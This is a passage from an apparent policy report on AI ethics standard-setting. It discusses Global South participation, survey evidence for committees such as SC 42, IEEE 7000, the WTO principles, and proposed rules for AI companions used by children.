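Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued joint demands before the meeting. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that they wanted a global moratorium on selling or using AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as social scoring and remote biometric recognition. They also asked for a binding treaty on companies' human rights abuses, publicly funded computing power for researchers in developing countries, and a right for communities to decide how others use their data. They argued that developing countries supply AI's cheap labour, minerals and energy but have little power over it.

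Southern groups don't all make the same case in this debate. The Group of 77's statement didn't mention human rights, but the Southern networks based their demands on them. Nobody elected these networks, so they don't necessarily represent public opinion in their countries, but they raised subjects that the usual polls about AI leave out. A survey asking whether people feel comfortable with driverless cars can't show what they think about who owns the computers or how much companies pay the workers who label the data.

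After the meeting, five coalitions, including these two, reviewed it in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that other participants had few chances to talk directly with governments. They also asked the organisers to help people from the Global South get visas, without which some can't attend even if their countries are invited.

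### The United States and China

The two countries that lead AI development took very different approaches to the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States participated only at working level, and that its representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. China presented itself as a partner of developing countries. In *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, an article for China's state news agency, Xinhua, 王 and 陈 (2026) quote Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Song said that countries in the Global South generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety auditing and standard-setting, and that China was helping them build it through the UN. His description of the capacity gap agrees with what Roberts and Ziosi heard. China's help could also bring it influence, because countries that learn standard-setting from China may become more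 likely to support its proposals.

China and the United States are each building their own groups. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host in Shanghai. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories by the end of June. Neither group writes ethics standards now, but if they began to, a company or government could choose whichever rules suited it best.

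Even without rival organisations, wide membership doesn't guarantee that countries take part. The General Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't record a vote.

ISO and IEC seem to do better than these other bodies. Americans and Chinese lead groups within the same AI committee and have continued to produce standards together. One reason may be that they only have to agree on testing methods and documentation, not on whose values should prevail. If the committee tried to settle more moral questions, it could face the same conflicts that make agreement at the UN so difficult.

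### Surveys and unequal participation

Supporters of measured consensus could propose surveys to remedy unequal participation. Answering a questionnaire takes perhaps 20 minutes, while learning to take part in a committee takes more than 18 months. A survey can also reach people whose national body abstains or has never joined.

Suppose SC 42 is drafting a standard on hiring software, and company experts in several delegations want employers to keep their selection rates secret. A survey finds that 70% of adults in Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia want employers to publish them. A Kenyan delegate with five hours a week for committee work could use this result without organising any research, and the other members could no longer assume that nobody outside the committee objected. The survey might also correct the delegate's own assumptions, since the delegate could be an engineer with little idea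 of what job applicants think.

But the survey wouldn't give Kenya more experts or Consumers International a vote. If a delegate claimed that the respondents had misunderstood the question, the respondents couldn't reply. The survey may also leave out the same people as the committee, since about 2.2 billion people are offline and many polls of AI opinion cover few African countries.

The committee could also ask an easier question, such as whether employers should check hiring software for bias. Perhaps 95% of people would say yes. Because the question avoids the points the delegates dispute, they could cite the answer in support of either draft, including the one that keeps the selection rates secret. The companies would then get the standard they wanted and a claim to worldwide public support that they could not have made on their own. Kenya's abstention might be mistaken for consent,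 because Kenyans would appear to have approved the standard.

The AI Standards Hub in the UK and the standards agency NIST in the United States have invited a wider range of people to comment on drafts, and then passed the comments to the committees. Some civil-society interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that anything short of full participation would not give them meaningful influence. Survey respondents usually have even less influence, because they never see the draft.

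Full participation also has drawbacks. Some interviewees complained that newcomers who couldn't attend regularly had reopened questions on which the committee had nearly reached consensus. A standards body short of time and money might therefore be tempted to commission a survey instead of paying for more people to attend. That would be the worst use of a survey, because the companies and countries that already dominate the committee would then decide how to interpret the public's answers.

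## How a standards body could use evidence of agreement

A committee that pays for proper participation can still learn a lot from surveys, interviews and public discussions. The more it relies on this evidence to make a decision, the better the evidence must be. A poll with an unrepresentative sample may be good enough to justify adding a topic to an agenda, but it is far too weak to justify a rule for every product in the world.

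### Five uses, from weakest to strongest

Evidence of agreement is easiest to use for choosing topics. A committee needs only a sign that many people care about a topic, or that a few people have a lot at stake. Counts of published guidelines can supply this, and so can an open question at the end of a survey. The committee can later drop a topic that turns out not to matter. Omissions do more damage because nobody notices them. A committee that took its agenda from guidelines would hardly discuss labour rights, and one that took it from multiple-choice polls would discuss only what the pollsters had listed.

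A standards body can check whether its terms translate by interviewing people, without a large sample. A dozen or two interviews in each language may reveal that a word is misunderstood, though not how many people misread it. "Emotional dependency" sounds like a problem in English. But the everyday Japanese word *amae*, the subject of a well-known 1971 book by the psychiatrist Takeo Doi, means relying on another person's indulgence, which can be a pleasant part of a close relationship. If a translator used a word like *amae* for "emotional dependency", two national bodies could vote for the same clause and mean different things by it.

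Evidence can also show drafters where their rules differ from public views. They can still follow their own judgement, but they have to explain the difference. To provide this evidence, a survey must show respondents the draft rule, or examples of how a product that follows it would behave. The sample must also be good enough to rule out that the difference comes from who happened to answer. With poor evidence, drafters might drop a sound clause because they wrongly believe most people oppose it.

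Setting a default that countries or users may change requires more evidence. The committee needs a proper sample in each country, and it needs to know who would have to change the setting and whether they could. A wrong default does little harm to an adult who can quickly switch it off, but a child whose parents control the account may be unable to change it.

A standards body needs the most evidence of agreement when it sets a rule that fixes an outcome. Large majorities should favour the rule in every country and every sizeable group, however pollsters word the question, and after people have heard the case against it. The body also needs a moral reason for the rule that doesn't depend on how many people support it. Public support for self-driving cars that save children doesn't meet these requirements, because it depended on which options the researchers offered. Krügel and Uhl's eight-country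 experiment on everyday driving risks comes closer.

### A procedure in nine steps

No standards body appears to have run all of these steps for an AI standard, but several have a record elsewhere.

1. Define the question and list the people it affects. The committee writes out the draft rule, at least one alternative and the drawbacks of each. The list includes people who never use the product but have to live with it. *Tried by companies, which list affected people when they design products; a proposal for committees.*
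2. Sample those people, with extra interviews in small groups. *Tried: pollsters do this routinely.*
3. Test the wording and translations. Interviewers ask people to explain the question in their own words, and random halves of the sample get different versions. *Tried, by Gallup and by Bigman and Gray among others.*
4. Let people deliberate. Participants hear the best case for each rule, discuss it and answer again. *Tried on electoral reform and tax, and in a lighter online form on AI.*
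5. Report the results by group, including how often the same people end up on the losing side. *The first half is common practice; the second is a proposal.*
6. Screen the options against human rights, using lawyers from outside the committee. *Tools exist for assessing AI systems; using one on a draft clause is a proposal.*
7. Choose between an outcome rule, a process rule and a local default. *Committees already make this choice; basing it on public evidence is a proposal.*
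8. Publish the dissent and the reasons for the decision. *Courts do this; for a standards committee it is a proposal.*
9. Set a date for review, and repeat the survey before it. *Standards bodies already review their standards; the repeat survey is a proposal.*

Step 2 matters because ordinary samples contain too few members of small groups. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a country. A random sample of 1,000 people will include about 20 of its members, which gives a margin of error of 22 percentage points. With 200 members, the margin falls to 7 points. Pollsters would need a random sample of about 10,000 to reach 200 members, so they recruit the extra members separately and count each of the 200 as a tenth of a person in the national total.

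The human rights check works best if the committee also does a quick version before the survey. Otherwise it may spend a year asking people about a rule it could never adopt, and then have to tell a majority that it can't act on their answer.

As a rough guide for step 7, an outcome rule fits when every large group backs the same answer and human rights law supports it. If people share a worry but not an answer, a process rule is safer. A local default suits questions where opinion differs mainly between countries and a wrong setting does little harm to anyone who can't change it. When people within each country disagree and the harm is serious either way, none of these fits, and legislatures and courts should probably decide.

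### How IEEE 7000 draws out values

The existing standard closest to the early steps is IEEE 7000, which IEEE approved in 2021 and ISO and IEC adopted through a fast-track procedure the next year. The joint edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). It sets out five processes for a team designing a product: explore where and how people will use it, elicit and rank values, turn the values into requirements, design against threats to those values, and keep the stakeholders informed. The team must consider values relevant to "the culture where the system is to be deployed".

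Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how the elicitation works. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler was a member. The team puts three questions to a broad group of stakeholders, each taken from a moral theory:

- Utilitarianism: what values would the product help or harm if people used it on a large scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to their character in the long run?
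- Duty ethics: which principles does it affect that the team thinks society must keep?

Where a culture has its own philosophical or spiritual tradition, the standard encourages teams to ask a fourth question based on it. A team building a companion chatbot for Johannesburg could draw on Ubuntu and ask how the product would affect users' ties with other people. This is welcome, but the local question is still an extra alongside the three standard ones, which come from European philosophy.

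The team asks open questions because a ready-made list can influence the answers. At the Vienna University of Economics and Business, students assessed a system that tracked older customers inside a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list of values that included privacy, named privacy as the main issue. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop, who cared most about getting help quickly. This was a small classroom exercise, and it doesn't show whether the list or the conversations made the difference. It is still a good reason to interview people before writing the questionnaire.

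Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the values, without trading them off against each other. Their seven criteria include whether the company treats people merely as a means to an end, and whether it has considered existing ethical guidelines. Privacy can move back above helpfulness at this stage, because laws and human rights agreements protect it. The team breaks each value into testable requirements. "Privacy" might lead to "informed consent", and then to a rule that an ordinary person must be able to find and understand the information at once. For each requirement, the team lists what could go wrong and adds a safeguard. A document called the value register records the whole chain, so an auditor can trace a button on the screen back to the value behind it.

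In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. Students examining a Viennese telemedicine company found 54 ways it could harm values and 63 ways it could promote them. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said that the method changed 80 to 85% of how one designs a system and that they would use it again. These reports come from people who helped create the method. They suggest that it identifies many concerns, but not that users of the finished products are better off.

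IEEE 7000 also doesn't measure consensus, since each company chooses whom to invite and its leaders take part in the ranking. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants responded in 2017 when told that a user was sad. The American Alexa said it wished it had arms to give a cuddle, while the Russian assistant from Yandex replied that nobody had promised life would be fun. Both companies could have followed IEEE 7000 and kept these answers. If companies agreed to share their value registers, a standards committee could learn more by collecting them from many companies and countries and looking for values that recur.

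### The WTO's six principles

A committee's use of public evidence also has to fit the principles for international standards that the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted in 2000. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How does the regular work of WTO influence regional trade agreements?*, call them arguably the most important decision that committee had taken in more than 20 years. The text appears in WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017):

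- **Transparency:** the standards body announces its plans early, makes drafts available and allows enough time for written comments.
- **Openness:** relevant bodies from every WTO member can join and take part at every stage, without discrimination.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process doesn't favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and it seeks to take account of everyone concerned and reconcile conflicting arguments.
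- **Effectiveness and relevance:** the standard meets real regulatory and market needs and doesn't distort competition or stifle innovation.
- **Coherence:** standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- **Development dimension:** the body looks for practical ways to help developing countries take part, so that it doesn't exclude them in effect.

None of these principles mentions public opinion. Transparency is a good reason for a committee to publish its questionnaire and results alongside the draft. The third principle limits what a survey can do, because a percentage can't reconcile conflicting arguments. A committee that used a poll in place of comments would have trouble showing that it had tried to reconcile them.

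Under the fourth principle, standards should preferably be based on performance rather than design. A ladder standard, for example, would state the weight the ladder must hold and leave the material to the maker. Applied to ethics, this seems to favour rules about outcomes. But under the same principle, standards should not favour the requirements of some countries when others have different needs, so an outcome rule that suits only a global majority would be hard to defend.

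The principles describe how standards bodies should work, and practice can fall short. In ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), the head of its standards bureau says that "All participants' voices are heard". ITU's annual governance report from the same year describes participation in AI standards as skewed. Both can be true, since a body can listen to every participant and still miss those who couldn't come. World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?* reports that high-income countries take part in 228 international standards committees on average, and describes a stark imbalance between them and poorer countries. Progress on coherence is more visible, as ITU, ISO and IEC now have a shared database of AI standards that also includes IEEE's.

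### AI companions for children

Suppose a committee is drafting a standard on AI companions, which are chatbots sold as friends or sources of emotional support, and must decide what to require when the user is a child. The best-known global figures come from CIP's Global Dialogues. In 2025, 80.7% of participants saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, but 87.4% feared emotional dependency and 73.1% supported actively discouraging attachment.

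These large majorities overlap. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 68% both valued AI for education and feared dependency (80.7 + 87.4 − 100), and at least 14% feared dependency but didn't support discouraging attachment (87.4 − 73.1). The participants also weren't simply hostile to AI companionship, since only 12.6% thought the risks generally outweighed the benefits when CIP asked about a lonely older person.

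According to the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP's) *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, 73.1% of participants wanted schools and parents to discourage emotional bonds with AI. They weren't agreeing to a rule for manufacturers, though the figure could easily be misused to support one. Someone might want parents to discourage sweets without wanting to ban them from shops. CIP's accounts also differ on whether the 80% or so were praising AI in general or AI companions as educational tools. A committee would need to know which before it exempted "educational" companions from a rule.

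CIP argues in the same article that cultures differ too much for universal AI rules to work. Its main evidence is a question about AI's effect on personal relationships, on which agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. But each round had only about 1,000 participants in 70 countries, and the article doesn't give the number from each region. Both percentages could have come from samples of just eight people (one in eight and seven in eight), so the gap between the two most extreme regions could be largely chance.

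These figures measure what adults think about children. Parents took a less strict view than other adults and were more likely to use AI companions themselves (54.5% versus 42.2%). Their less strict view may come from knowing better what the products do or from defending their own habits.

5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI* (2026) reports the views of 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries. A group of 13 children and young people helped write the survey and interpret the results. The top worry was fake information, at 68%, while 29% worried about AI replacing human relationships. Adults who fear dependency above all may be overlooking what bothers children most. But 53% said AI should never be designed to manipulate them or make them addicted. Unlike the adults' 73.1%, this figure measures a view about products, which is what a product standard needs.

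Some children also benefit from these conversations. In the survey, 17% liked that AI made them feel supported or heard, and 10% had used it to find help when they felt unsafe, scared or uncomfortable. A rule that made every chatbot refuse to discuss feelings would take away these benefits. The survey has limits, since it averaged 23 children per country, left out everyone under 10, and was run by organisers who campaign for children's rights.

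*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a larger national survey, shows which young people a rule would affect most. It covered 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 and was conducted for the country's online safety regulator. Only 8% had ever used an AI companion, but the figure was higher among children with a disability and among teenagers who were gay, bisexual or otherwise not heterosexual. Both groups were also more likely to talk to AI about their feelings or ask it for mental health advice. The non-heterosexual teenagers had more harmful experiences with AI as well, so they have more to lose from either a strict rule or no rule. The researchers recruited children through their parents from an online panel, and some teenagers may have hidden how they use AI. Only 34 trans and gender-diverse children took part, too few to analyse separately.

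The definition of an AI companion matters as much as the rule. In a 2025 American survey presented by Robb, 72% of teenagers had used one, a far higher share than in the Australian survey. The surveys covered different countries and ages, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from what counted as a companion. The Australian researchers classified products by how companies market them, which makes ChatGPT an assistant. Yet half of the children who had used assistants had done so for personal or social reasons. That is about 39% of all the children surveyed, nearly five times the share who had used a companion. A rule limited to products sold as companions would miss most of what worries people, and UNICEF's *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* notes that general chatbots increasingly offer companionship features.

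| Possible rule | Kind | How far the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat emotional dependency as a risk that the standard must cover | Choice of topic | Well |
| Makers test for signs of dependency in each age group and publish the results | Process rule | Fairly well, though experts must define the signs |
| Companion features stay off for under-16s until a parent turns them on | Local default | Weakly: these surveys didn't ask about it |
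| A chatbot must not use guilt or fear to stop a child from leaving | Outcome rule | Partly: many children reject manipulation, but adults weren't asked about this rule |
| No AI companions for anyone under 18 | Outcome rule | Not at all |

The ban on guilt and fear also has support from outside the surveys. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects children from exploitation and gives them a right to be heard in matters that affect them. The committee could reasonably add the ban and the testing rule to its draft now and take both through the nine steps.

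A standards body would need new evidence on the parental switch. A survey could show adults and children the rule and explain that it protects some children while cutting others off from support they can't find at home. Interviewers should speak to disabled and gay teenagers in private, with help available afterwards. Some facts are also missing. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* lists differences by culture, language and disability among the questions researchers still have to study.

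### What companies and governments have done with such evidence

*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, reports that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the Global Dialogues "to stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". It also reports that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa drew on the findings for advisory reports and plans for buying AI. These are the organisers' own claims, and the review doesn't name a rule, contract or product feature that changed as a result.

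The numbers also need checking before anyone relies on them. The review reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants, while CIP's index for the same year reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. The review also reports that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. The index gives only 37% for that statement, and 58% for those who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. CIP publishes its data, so a committee can check these figures against the original answers.

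CIP is also trying to turn opinions into tests for AI models. Its research director, Agnew, describes early work that uses the survey answers to check how well a model predicts the views of particular groups. This could help expose the errors in simulated respondents. In another project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 107 criteria for judging whether a model is politically biased. The criteria came from public discussion, but their existence doesn't show that any developer has changed a model to meet them.

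*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system drafted changes to close these gaps, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

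This is close to the third use, showing drafters where they depart from public views. OpenAI reported that the evidence had led to changes, and outsiders can compare published versions of the Model Spec. But the 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may have made it more likely to agree with people. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also acknowledges that people judged each prompt by itself and might, for instance, approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety. The company kept the final decision, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

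It is harder to check whether governments have used such evidence. Australia's regulator says its survey of children will inform its education and enforcement work. New Australian codes on age-restricted material in AI services took effect on 9 March 2026, five days after the interviews ended, so the results can't have shaped them. *Me & AI* was prepared for the UN's July meeting on AI governance. The chairs' summary of that meeting stressed protecting children, but the chairs might well have done so without *Me & AI*.

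### Cost, delay and manipulation

At an assumed $20 per interview, a full survey of 1,000 people in each of SC 42's 49 participating countries would cost nearly $1 million, before translation and the extra work in small groups. For most standards, the money would be better spent helping delegates from poorer countries attend. A committee can reduce the cost by collecting only as much evidence as each use requires. Twenty interviews per language are enough to test a term, and several committees could share one large survey on children and AI.

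Delay is less of a problem if the work starts early. The Australian interviews took a month, while an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. A committee could test its wording during the 12-week vote on the proposal and have results before members comment on the first full draft. Deliberation takes longer, so committees should save it for the few clauses that involve a serious moral choice.

The more influence surveys have, the more tempting it is to manipulate them. A company can pay for a poll with a question that is easy to agree with, or urge its users to respond to an open consultation. Software can also answer online surveys now. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported an AI respondent that passed nearly all the checks researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. Random samples reached by phone or in person are harder to fake than volunteers on a website. It would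 also help if people on opposite sides of a dispute wrote the questionnaire together and published it, along with a plan for analysing the answers, before the interviews. It would then be harder for either side to reject the method because it disliked the result.

Opinion will shift whatever the committee does, and the products may shift it. If companions become common, people may come to accept them because they are better than expected, or only because their friends have one. IEEE reviews its standards at least every ten years, which is too slow for rules that depend on attitudes to a new product. A committee could repeat a short survey every two years and reopen a default when a majority in any large group changes sides. It shouldn't reopen a protection based on children's rights merely because it has become less popular.

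Local defaults raise a harder problem because the people who most need protection may be a minority in their own country. Suppose a national body, with majority support, sets AI companions to alert parents whenever a child talks about being gay. This setting would fit the country's values, but it could get some children beaten or thrown out of their homes. Letting users change the setting wouldn't help children whose parents control the password.

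The standard could therefore set a minimum that no local default may go below. For companions, it might require that a product never reveal a child's sexuality or religious doubts to anyone, and always show a child in danger how to get help. Where a law requires disclosure, the certificate should state this. National bodies would have to approve the minimum, though, and it would fail if about a quarter of the votes were against it. The committee might win approval only for the rule about children in danger.
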